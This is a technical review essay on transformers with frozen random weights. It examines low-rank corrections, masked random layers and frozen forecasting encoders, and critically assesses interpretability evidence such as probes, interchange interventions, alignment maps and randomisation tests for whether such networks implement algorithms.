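In a control by Hazan and colleagues with $W_{\text{seed}}=0$, rank-2 corrections alone reached 91.0%, far above the 68.0% they reached with a new backbone every epoch. This contradicts the paper's explanation for the collapse at low rank, which is that a small correction needs the backbone as a stable reference. A good solution without the backbone existed, but training failed to find it while the random signals kept changing. Resampling shows that the trained weights adapt to one particular draw of the backbone, as they would to any fixed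 signal that passes through them.

Hazan and colleagues also drew the digit classifier's backbone from 22 families of distributions, including Gaussian, sparse, heavy-tailed and binary ones. At rank 8, every family averaged between 96.2% and 96.4%. They conclude that the random values are interchangeable, but an all-zero backbone scored 96.3%, so the distribution may not matter on this task because the backbone itself doesn't matter. The size of the weights matters in deeper networks. Without suitable scaling or normalisation, an eight-layer graph network started with a loss of about 170 billion.

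**Swapping backbones.** In another experiment, one set of rank-4 corrections was used with three random backbones. The model recognised the digits 1 to 3 with one backbone, 4 to 6 with another, and 7 to 9 with the third, each with 97 to 99% accuracy. The random weights therefore influence the output. But the researchers trained the corrections to respond differently to each backbone, so the backbone may simply act as a label for the task, which a trained model could get from an extra input.

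### What happens without the backbone?

The control with $W_{\text{seed}}=0$ removes the backbone from the start. On handwritten digits, the corrections alone scored 91.0%, 94.5% and 96.3% at ranks 2, 4 and 8, within the range of the models that had a backbone. The backbone helped only at rank 1, where models with one scored at least 85.1%, compared with 82.9% without it.

Hazan and colleagues also report almost identical scores after removing the backbone from models trained with it, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. When they varied the seed behind a small trained classifier, its accuracy averaged only 60.0%, and in the three-backbone experiment, changing the seed changed which digits the model recognised. Perhaps both sets of backbone-free scores come from models trained without a backbone.

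They report no such control for language models, but *GaLore* (2024), a paper on reducing training memory, contains a close substitute. Its baselines for training language models from scratch include Low-Rank and LoRA. A follow-up paper, *Q-GaLore* (2024), defines Low-Rank as replacing each weight matrix with a product of two thin trained matrices, and LoRA as adding such a product to a frozen matrix. With no pretrained model to start from, the frozen matrix was presumably the random initialisation. The table gives perplexity for four models of increasing size.

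| Training tokens | 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 6.4 billion | 13.1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained product only | 78.2 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 142.5 |
| Frozen matrix plus trained product | 35.0 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 19.2 |

The frozen matrix helps a great deal here. Part of the reason must be that it makes training easier, because the largest model without it did worse than the smallest one.

A frozen matrix can also help a lot without computing anything useful, as a proof by Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, makes clear. Suppose two linear layers have to reproduce a given matrix, and training may add only a rank-1 correction to each. If both frozen matrices are the identity, this is easy:

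$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1+4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1+2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the frozen matrices, the product of the two corrections has rank at most 1, so it cannot equal the rank-2 matrix on the right. The identity matrices let each layer pass on the directions that its own correction maps to zero, but they contribute nothing specific to the task. Random matrices also do this because they are almost always invertible.

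In *GaLore*'s transformers, residual connections already carry token vectors past each layer, so passing signals along can't be the only way the frozen matrices help. They may also supply useful random features inside the MLPs, or let attention heads read more directions. Replacing the random matrices with fixed, simply structured ones that still preserve the signal would help distinguish these explanations.

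### Frozen encoders in forecasting

*Frozen in Time* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to forecasting. Its model takes short stretches of a time series as tokens, and the middle of its three transformer layers is frozen. The model came first or second on six of seven datasets, with results close to those of the fully trained model it is based on.

They also froze all five layers of a larger version and trained only the output layer that makes the forecast. The table gives the mean squared error on hourly electricity data, with a simple linear forecaster for comparison.

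| Hours ahead | Fully trained | Alternate layers frozen | All layers frozen | Linear model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| 192 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.414 | 0.405 |
| 336 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| 720 | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.472 |

The fully frozen encoder matches the trained one at short range and beats it at long range. Singh and colleagues conclude that random layers provide rich enough features for competitive forecasts. But the linear model, which has no encoder, does at least as well at 96 and 192 hours. It does worse at longer range. This could mean that the random features help there, but the two models also prepare their input differently.

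The number of random layers made little difference. The error at 720 hours was 0.435 with two frozen layers and 0.440 with five. Singh and colleagues do not report a test with no frozen layers, where the same output layer is trained directly on the embedded input, so the good forecasts may come more from the output layer than from the frozen encoder.

### Could the trained parts run the algorithm alone?

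In a random transformer, only the frozen layers can combine information from different tokens. Once at least one attention layer is trained or has a trained correction, trained weights can do this too.

With enough rank, the corrections can implement an entire algorithm. Zeng and Lee proved that such corrections can turn a random network of ReLU layers into any network of the same width that is no deeper. If the frozen network has $M$ layers for every layer of the target, corrections of rank $D/M$ are enough at width $D$. For example, an eight-layer random network of width 512 can reproduce any two-layer network of that width with rank-128 corrections. These corrections contain about 1.05 million trained weights, twice as many as the target has. In the proof, large trained biases keep the random layers in their linear range, and the corrections then change the product of the matrices into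 the target's, leaving no useful computation from the random weights.

Zeng and Lee's theorem for transformers without residual connections requires low-rank corrections with a rank of half the width to reproduce any model of the same size. That rank would be 832 for Hazan and colleagues' largest language model, which used rank 8. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the model's corrections could account for its performance on their own.

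A single retrieval step needs much less. With corrections to the query and key matrices, the matrix that determines a head's attention scores becomes a sum of four terms. Leaving out constants and the scales $\beta$, it is

$$W_q^\top W_k+W_q^\top B_kA_k+A_q^\top B_q^\top W_k+A_q^\top B_q^\top B_kA_k$$

The first term is random, the next two combine random and trained weights, and the last is entirely trained. At rank 8, the last term can compare tokens along eight directions, enough to give each of 127 markers its own pattern of eight plus and minus signs. A marker then scores 8 against its own pattern and at most 6 against any other, and larger weights can widen that gap as much as needed. A retrieval head in such a model could therefore work without using the random weights.

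Neither Shen and colleagues nor Hazan and colleagues looked for an algorithm of this kind. Anyone who found a retrieval head in one of Hazan and colleagues' models could calculate the four terms separately and see which produces the attention pattern. In a reservoir transformer, they could check whether the matching happens in a frozen layer or in one of its trained neighbours.

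## How can one test whether a random network implements an algorithm?

Very different algorithms can give the same answers, so testing whether a network implements a particular one requires evidence about its intermediate steps. For random transformers, the published evidence about those steps consists mostly of an attention plot for one short list and a circle in the token vectors. Such pictures are the weakest kind of evidence. Probes, which read a variable from the activations, give somewhat stronger evidence, and interventions, which change the activations and measure the effect on the output, give stronger evidence still. But even interventions can give perfect results on untrained networks, so they also need a suitable comparison.

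### Attention plots and single matrices

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with several types of bracket, such as `[()]`. The textbook way to predict which closing bracket may come next is to keep a stack of open ones, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that pick out the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues found that this attention pattern was not typical, even in models with at least 97% accuracy.

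They also proved that attention has a lot of freedom here. Suppose the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and nesting depth. A matched pair has no effect on what may follow it, so inserting more pairs must not change the prediction. Normalisation rescales the output of the second layer's attention, so if each pair left even a small remainder, enough pairs would drown out everything else. The two brackets therefore have to cancel:

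$$e^{s_o(q)}\,v_o+e^{s_c(q)}\,v_c=0$$

A later closing bracket $q$ gives scores $s_o(q)$ and $s_c(q)$ to the opening and closing brackets of the pair. Their value vectors, after normalisation has subtracted the mean, are $v_o$ and $v_c$, which do not depend on $q$. Their attention-weighted contributions can therefore cancel for every $q$ only if the difference $s_o(q)-s_c(q)$ is always the same. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including a uniform one, which contains no information about how brackets match.

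The proof that such patterns are good enough relies on a six-layer MLP to decode the attention output. A random transformer's MLPs are frozen, so fewer patterns may work in it. Still, Zhong and Andreas's prefix-sum model nearly solved their parenthesis task without attending selectively, so a plot of a random transformer's attention on this task could easily mislead.

Inspecting individual weight matrices is also unreliable. Wen and colleagues proved that one can approximate any transformer by pruning (deleting some weights from) a larger random one. The remaining weights keep their random values, so a single matrix may look random even though the whole network carries out an algorithm. In a random transformer, the interior matrices are identical before and after training, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the model can retrieve anything.

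### Probes

A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Random layers preserve a lot of information about the input. Suppose an untrained head attends evenly to all the parentheses so far, and let $v_($ and $v_)$ be its value vectors for the two symbols. Leaving out the position vectors, its output after $t$ symbols is

$$a_t=\frac{v_(+v_)}{2}+\frac{d_t}{t}\cdot\frac{v_(-v_)}{2}$$

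where $d_t$ is the nesting depth. A linear probe could read $d_t/t$ from this vector before any training. This is the quantity that the first layer of Zhong and Andreas's hand-built circuit computes, so finding it in a trained model would hardly show that the model uses that circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A transformer with independent, continuously distributed random weights almost surely gives different activations to any two different inputs, at every layer. In exact arithmetic, the activations therefore determine the whole input, and a flexible enough probe could compute any function of it. The proof does not quite cover transformers with frozen random internals, because their trained embeddings depend on the frozen weights, but there is little reason to expect two inputs to produce the same activations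 in practice.

### Swapping activations

The simplest intervention is to switch off a component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how this can fail. A network copies an input bit $X$ into two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. But if the network runs on $X=0$ and $A$ is given the value it has when $X=1$, the output changes to 1, which shows that $A$ matters. The same test works for $B$. This kind of redundancy is likely in a wide random transformer, because training can align a token's vector with several frozen heads at once.

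In the framework of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable of the algorithm. The main test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another.

Sutter and colleagues use a task in which the network receives four items and has to decide whether two comparisons agree:

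$$(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)$$

One possible algorithm first works out whether $x_1=x_2$ and whether $x_3=x_4$, and then compares the two results. Suppose someone claims that a certain activation holds the first result. To test this, they run the network on a base input and on a source input, copy that activation from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue:

| Run | $x_1=x_2$? | $x_3=x_4$? | Output |
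|---|---|---|---|
| Base: P, P, Q, R | yes | no | no |
| Source: P, Q, R, R | no | yes | no |
| Base with the first result from the source | no | no | **yes** |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but after the swap the algorithm gives "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", the activation can't hold only the source's final answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

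Networks rarely store a variable in a single neuron, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map $\phi$. This is an invertible function that rewrites the activations $h$ as new coordinates. The swap replaces a chosen set $S$ of these coordinates and then converts the result back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h^{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h^{\text{base}})\big)$$

The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust the map $\phi$ until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. The network stays fixed, but the map is trained on the right answers, so a high accuracy could reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network does.

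### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the map, this problem is as bad as it could be. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, there is an alignment map with perfect interchange accuracy:

1. There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
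4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like an enormous lookup table. It rewrites the activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input. After a swap, the coordinates therefore identify both the source and the base, which is enough to determine the algorithm's output. The map then converts this combination into an activation vector that makes the rest of the network produce that output. Such a vector always exists by the third assumption, and there are uncountably many by continuity, so the map never has to use the same one twice. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen vector into an output.

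The fifth assumption ensures that the network also answers correctly without a swap. If a test counts only runs with a swap, even a network that cannot do the task could get a perfect score, because the map can change the activations in every counted run.

Sutter and colleagues used a small MLP with three hidden layers of 16 units for the comparison task and invertible neural networks for their flexible maps. The most flexible map reached over 80% interchange accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even on an untrained MLP that had not learned to compare anything.

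They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible maps gave near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest models never learned the task even with full training. When they trained a map for the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped. Such drops are often seen when a network learns a task, but here only the map was being trained.

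Linear maps behaved differently. In the 410-million model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained small networks to use a particular algorithm. The task was

$$\big[(x_1=x_2)\wedge(x_3=x_4)\big]\ \vee\ \big[(x_3=x_4)\wedge(x_5=x_6)\big]$$

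A network can compute the two brackets and join them with "or". Alternatively, it can compute $x_3=x_4$ once and combine it with whether either of the other pairs matches. With linear maps in the second layer, the algorithm the network had learned scored almost 100%, and the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm it was. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost 100%. This is good evidence that limiting the map makes the test more informative, although it comes from one small task.

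The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited sample or that a map found that way would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tried to match the comparison network to an algorithm that stores the whole of $x_1$, flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy on new inputs. The maps could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but did not exceed 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million.

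Generalisation can be a useful test in itself. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the test sentences contained only new names, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and the linear map also did reasonably well. For a random transformer that retrieves values, an equivalent test would fit the map on lists with some of the markers and test it on lists with others.

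### Spurious pathways through linear maps

Even linear maps can find a variable that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour does not change.

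Let $g$ be this neuron's value, and let $n$ be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". A rotation by 45° mixes the two:

$$z=\frac{g+n}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{g-n}{\sqrt2}$$

Suppose $n=-0.5$ for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Copying $z$ from the second sentence into the first raises the first sentence's $z$ by $\sqrt2$. Since $n=(z-w)/\sqrt2$, this raises $n$ by 1, to +0.5, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The rotation created this apparent link between gender and the model's choice of verb.

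The same can happen without an artificial neuron. *Parasite Features* found such spurious variables with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. For this to happen, a map needs one direction that separates the inputs by the variable and another that pushes the output towards the desired answer. A random transformer probably has many directions of both kinds, because its wide random layers spread the input over many directions that the model may never use, and the trained unembedding turns some directions into answers.

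For retrieval, one can avoid alignment maps altogether, because the variable has an obvious location. If the two heads in Zhong and Andreas's plot work as they appear to, the first-layer head labels each value with the marker before it. The following lists would test this:

| List | Expected answer |
|---|---:|
| Base: a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b | 2 |
| Source: a 5 d 6 c 7 b 8 b | 8 |
| Base with the head's output at positions 4 and 8 from the source | **4** |

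After the swap, the value 2 carries the label d and the value 4 carries the label b. If the second layer uses the label to find the value, the answer should change from 2 to 4. Copying the source's answer would not explain that change, because 4 isn't the right answer to either list. If the answer stays at 2, other heads may also carry the label, and one could swap their outputs too. Nobody has reported this experiment on a random transformer, but it needs no training beyond the model's own.

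### Randomisation tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard methods at the time reported brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes that researchers also run their methods on networks that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for.

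Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of an explanation on the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe or of interchange interventions. The researcher builds $B$ randomised networks, applies the whole method to each one, including any search for a map, and records the scores $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$. The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The test is valid for any $B$, but the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. With 20 randomised networks, the minimum is 0.048.

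The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes used the activations of BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

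A third experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last randomised layer. By the end of the network, probes did significantly better on the pretrained layers than on the randomised ones. This comparison separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the embeddings.

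### Which comparison suits a random transformer?

Redrawing all the weights of a fully trained network removes everything that training changed. In a random transformer, the only trained parts it removes are the embeddings and unembedding. The interior was already random, so redrawing it replaces one random draw with another from the same distribution.

A transformer with frozen random layers would almost always outperform a completely untrained one, but this would reveal little about what the frozen layers do. For example, even if the frozen layers of the story-writing model contributed nothing, its trained embedding tables would still make it far better than an untrained model.

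If one kept the trained tables and redrew only the interior, as in the experiment with places, the model would probably fail. That would confirm that the tables fit one particular interior, but it would not show what the tables and interior compute together.

One could also redraw the interior and then train new tables for it. The original and the $B$ comparison networks would all be random transformers from the same distribution, so the original would reach a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, even if every network contained a perfect retrieval circuit.

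A better approach is to keep the interior and change the parts that training altered. No published study of random transformers has made the last three comparisons in this table as a randomisation test. The final column gives what one could reasonably infer from each.

| Comparison network | Interior | Embeddings and unembedding | What a clear difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything redrawn | new | untrained | training the tables had some effect |
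| Interior redrawn | new | kept | the tables fit this interior |
| Interior redrawn, tables retrained | new | trained on the same task | this run is unusual |
| Starting tables restored | same | untrained | the result was not there before training |
| Token vectors shuffled | same | trained, but input vectors assigned to the wrong tokens | the result depends on which token has which vector |
| Tables retrained on another task | same | trained on a different rule | the result is specific to this task |

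**Restoring the starting tables** is the simplest of the three tests. It shows whether a probe or alignment map already succeeds with the same frozen layers before they receive useful inputs. The probe for average nesting depth would probably fail this test, because an untrained head already provides that information.

**Shuffling the token vectors** is a more demanding test because it keeps the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. For modular addition, the numbers would still lie on a circle, but in the wrong order. If an alignment map for addition still scored high, the map must have learned the addition itself.

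Shuffling the input vectors has the same effect as renaming the input tokens, so it can only test claims about particular tokens. For example, if each value attends to the marker before it, shuffling the markers among themselves will not change that pattern. The unembedding should not be shuffled with the same permutation, because the network would then do exactly the same addition under new names, and a flexible map could recover it.

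**Retraining on another task** again gives the interior useful inputs, but for a different purpose. For retrieval, the model could learn to return the value just before the matching marker in the list instead of the one just after it, so that 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b gives 1 instead of 2. The vocabulary, lists and frozen weights would stay the same. If an alignment map for the original rule scored just as well on this model, the map's success on the original model would be no evidence that the original model follows that rule. The control model would have to learn its own task well, since the map could score worse on a poorly trained model just because that model had not learned its task.

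Shuffling requires no further training of the network, so running 20 comparisons with a probe would take little compute. A researcher using an alignment map would have to repeat the search for each shuffled network, because a map fitted to the original would do worse on a shuffled one. Retraining the tables 20 times would require 20 more runs of a two-layer model, each starting from different embeddings.

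## Are the mechanisms learned or already present in the random weights?

Even if interventions confirmed that a random transformer retrieves values with two particular frozen heads, it would still be unclear whether training had produced that mechanism. Three research groups have each interpreted such results differently.

On the access view, the algorithm is in the random interior from the start. Zhong and Andreas write that embedding-only training can learn only functions that the random model "already implemented (up to a choice of encoding scheme)". Liu and colleagues propose the program view, in which the interior is a general-purpose machine and the embedding is its program. On the architecture view, transformers tend to form certain circuits whichever weights are trained. Dong and colleagues conclude this after finding induction heads in models with frozen queries and keys.

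The three views overlap. Liu and colleagues also write that many basic capabilities are already present in random transformers. Whether that conflicts with calling the embedding a program depends on what "present" means.

### What "already implemented" includes

Taken literally, an interior $F_0$ implements a function $f$ up to encoding if some pair of tables makes it compute $f$:

$$\text{there are } E,U \text{ such that}\quad U\,F_0(E(x))=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } x$$

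This definition is far too broad. By the universality theorem, almost every random attention-only interior that is wide enough can reproduce every smaller transformer. Under the definition, it therefore already implements retrieval, but also a version of retrieval that returns the wrong neighbour, and the meaningless output of every small untrained transformer. Calling retrieval "already implemented" therefore doesn't distinguish it from anything else a smaller transformer can compute.

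A more limited version of this argument doesn't need the theorem. If trained tables make a frozen interior add modulo 198, the same interior can also multiply nonzero remainders modulo 199. Each of these remainders is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents modulo 198, so it is enough to give each remainder the vectors that belonged to its exponent. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, with exponents 0 to 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, modulo 4. The result is 1, and $2^1=2$ is the remainder of 12 modulo 5.

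Any other renaming works too. With modulus 199, permuting the input vectors and the rows of the unembedding independently turns addition into

$$\frac{(199!)^2}{199\cdot198}\approx 2^{2460}$$

different operations. (The denominator removes the renamings that leave addition unchanged.) The interior is the same for all of them, so the tables must contain the roughly 2,460 bits that distinguish ordinary addition from the rest. That is a small amount compared with the 302,000 bits needed to list arbitrary answers for all 39,601 pairs. The interior could still supply the structure that all these operations share.

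### A reply from narrower models

Defenders of the access view can answer that real models are narrower than the theorem requires. For an attention-only model with two layers and two heads per layer, matching the output alone on the retrieval task's 256 tokens takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 columns, the full width of Zhong and Andreas's model. That leaves no columns for queries and keys, so the theorem guarantees nothing about retrieval at this width. But the parentheses task has only four tokens, so the same width is enough to imitate every such transformer with a head size of up to 84.

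The models also fail at some tasks, such as memorising a random list or imitating a wide network, so the frozen interior does limit which functions embedding-only training can reach. Retrieval and addition are within that limit. The view that training gives access to mechanisms already present in the random weights is therefore not trivial, since a model that could compute any function would have memorised the list too.

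But failure can have other causes. The list contains about nine bits for every trained parameter, whereas the rule for retrieval is short. Any general-purpose machine with limited memory can run short programs but not long ones. Zhong and Andreas partly accept this, writing that the embeddings must fully specify the memorised function. In effect, they adopt the program view for facts and the access view for algorithms, although both cases use the same kind of trained tables and frozen layers.

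Training can also fail to find tables that exist, as it did for Liu and colleagues' attention-only random model on 3-hop retrieval. So a model's failure at a task doesn't show that the function is absent from its interior.

The reply would be much stronger if models with random interiors could learn one rule but not another that was equally short and equally easy for a fully trained model. In the closest existing comparison, by Liu and colleagues, a hand-designed interior did better than a random one at multi-hop retrieval, but perhaps only because gradient descent found the hand-designed interior's tables more easily.

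### Where the task information lies

Researchers draw the random weights before the model sees any data, and the draw doesn't depend on the task. If $T$ is the task, the information that the interior contains about it is

$$I(F_0;\,T)=0$$

All task-specific information must therefore come from the trained tables. But the tables are useless without the frozen interior, because they were fitted to it.

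A mechanism can be both learned and already present in the random weights, as a long sequence of random bits illustrates. A given string of 20 bits turns up about once in every million positions, so a long enough sequence almost certainly contains it. But writing down its position takes about 20 bits, as many as writing down the string itself, so the string's presence in the sequence saves no information.

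A transformer is more useful than a list of random bits because its attention compares vectors and its MLPs combine them nonlinearly. These operations can make the description of an algorithm much shorter. Almost every random draw of the weights provides them, so they depend more on the architecture and the scale of the weights than on any particular random values.

The division of labour is easiest to see in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Its soft prompt contains one vector $p_i$ for each of $n$ sample points $x_i$, at which the desired function has the value $y_i$. For a new input $x$, the network should return an average of these values that gives nearby points more weight:

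$$f(x)\approx\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

The constant $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Softmax attention already computes an average of this form, so the prompt only has to produce the right scores and values. It does so if each $p_i$ solves the linear equations

$$A\,p_i=\frac{x_i}{h^2},\qquad b^\top p_i=\beta-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2},\qquad c^\top p_i=y_i$$

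The matrix $A$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ come from the random weights, and everything about the desired function is on the right-hand side. The constant $\beta$ keeps the input from attending too much to itself. The random layer compares and averages, using the function's values from the prompt. With enough sample points, this works for any function whose values don't change too abruptly, so it makes little sense to say that one of these functions was already present in the weights.

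### Embeddings, adapters and masks

Instead of training embeddings or adding adapters, one can choose a function by deleting some of the random weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did this for translation. They gave every frozen weight $W_{ij}$ a trainable score $S_{ij}$ and kept the weights with the highest scores:

$$W'=W\odot M,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S_{ij}\text{ is among the top }k\%\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

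Choosing the top scores has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats this step as if it left the scores unchanged. After training, only the random weights and the mask $M$ are needed.

They also used the same random weights in all six encoder layers, and did the same in the decoder, with a different mask for each layer. The table gives BLEU scores with half of the weights kept.

| Model | Embeddings | German–English | English–German |
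|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | trained | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| Masked random layer | random and masked | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masked random layer | from a trained model | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Masked random layer, twice as many layers | from a trained model | 31.51 | 21.76 |
| Masked random layer, twice the width | from a trained model | 34.14 | 25.24 |

The second row is the cleanest result, because no weight in that model has a trained value. It reaches 85% of the fully trained score on the smaller German–English dataset and 63% on the larger English–German one. The wide models reach 98% and 92%, but their embeddings come from trained translation models and may contain knowledge of the languages.

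Shen and colleagues describe the good sub-networks as hidden within the random one, which raises the same problem as "already implemented". Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 0.75 and has four random weights in parallel: 0.31, −0.62, 0.44 and 0.87. Keeping the first and third gives 0.75, while keeping the second and fourth would give 0.25. The mask chooses one of up to 16 different sums that the four weights can produce, so 0.75 was hidden in them only in the sense that the other possible sums were too.

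Reusing the layer provides more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between using six separately drawn random layers and using one random layer six times. The same weights could serve as both the first layer and the sixth, so any difference in what those two layers did must have come from the masks.

The best share of weights to keep also fits this interpretation. In translation, performance was worst when the model kept nearly all or nearly none of its weights and best at 50%, which Shen and colleagues explain by the number of possible masks. If a mask keeps a fraction $s$ of the weights, it can carry at most

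$$-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits per weight. This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and zero at 100%. The optimum isn't always at 50%, however, since on two language-understanding tasks it was at 70%.

The three methods differ greatly in how much information they can specify. The figures below are for the two-layer parenthesis model of width 1,024 and assume 16 bits per trained number.

| Method | Trained quantities | Storage | What they act on |
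|---|---:|---:|---|
| Embeddings and unembedding | 90,112 numbers | 1.4 million bits | input and output |
| Rank-8 adapters | 294,912 numbers | 4.7 million bits | every interior matrix |
| Masks | 25.2 million choices | 25.2 million bits | every interior weight |

These are upper limits on the information, and a trained model may use far less. Still, translation results roughly follow this order. Bogoychev's embedding-only model reached 18% of its fully trained score, while the masked models with random embeddings reached 63% and 85%. Bogoychev's model translated a different pair of languages, however. On the program view, more detailed instructions should let a random network do more. The access view fits the pattern only with the added assumption that translation, unlike retrieval, is not already present in the random weights.

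### Freezing the embeddings instead

The reverse experiment is to freeze the embeddings and train the interior. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, trained language models of up to 500 million parameters whose input vectors came from pictures of the written tokens. Characters that look alike got similar vectors, but the vectors contained nothing about meaning. The training loss was nearly the same as with ordinary trainable embeddings. With random black-and-white pixels instead of pictures, the model still learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

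Bochkov also reports that the frozen embeddings nearly doubled a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from 11.37 to 22.29. Both scores are below the 25 expected from guessing among four choices, so the result is not evidence of better reasoning. The lower score probably reflects trouble answering in the expected form.

The random-pixel result is more relevant here. Bochkov reasonably credits the trained layers, and nobody would infer that the pixels already contained English and the layers merely gave access to it. By the same standard, a transformer's success with a frozen interior doesn't show that the interior already contained the algorithm.

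The two experiments are not fully symmetric. A trained interior can do the embeddings' job, because its first layers can turn each token's fixed vector into a more useful one, but trained embeddings can't compare tokens with one another. A frozen interior therefore contributes more than random pixels do.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had already studied how an induction head forms around frozen embeddings. The researchers used a simplified two-layer model and froze the token vectors, position vectors, unembedding, and most value and output matrices at random values. They trained the matrix that determines the attention scores in each layer and the second layer's output matrix.

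The model can solve the task by storing pairs of vectors in these matrices. If $u_k$ is the random vector of token $k$ and $v_k$ is the scrambled copy that the first layer passes on, the second layer needs the matrix

$$M=\sum_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With the width of 128 and 65 tokens that Bietti and colleagues used, a matching pair has a score $u_k^\top M v_k$ of about 1, while a mismatched pair's score is typically about 0.14 in magnitude. Scaling up $M$ then sharpens the attention.

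In a random transformer, $M$ is random and training fits the vectors to it, whereas here training fits $M$ to random vectors. The score depends on both vectors and $M$, so training either the vectors or $M$ can produce the same match. An attention plot of the finished model would look the same in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it which had been trained.

### Does the architecture favour certain mechanisms?

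The architecture view explains well why attention patterns like those of an induction head have appeared whether researchers trained only the embeddings and unembedding, everything except the queries and keys, or attention with the embeddings frozen.

The retrieval task may leave little choice of mechanism. To retrieve a value, a network has to connect it with the marker next to it and then match that marker with the query. In Bietti and colleagues' version of the task, ordinary two-layer transformers reached 95 to 99% accuracy, while one-layer models reached about 55%. If almost any successful two-layer model has to work in roughly this way, finding the same pattern repeatedly doesn't show that the architecture is biased toward it. MixiT's failure at retrieval doesn't show such a bias either, only that the architecture can't do the task unless attention responds to the input.

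A preference for one solution would be easier to see on a task with several good ones, such as modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers often fail to distinguish between models sharing features, circuits or an algorithm. The earlier work it reviews found that different training settings led to different circuits, and that several circuits could coexist in one model. If there is a common solution, it is more abstract, such as arranging numbers on circles, and a bias towards it is weaker than a bias towards a specific circuit.

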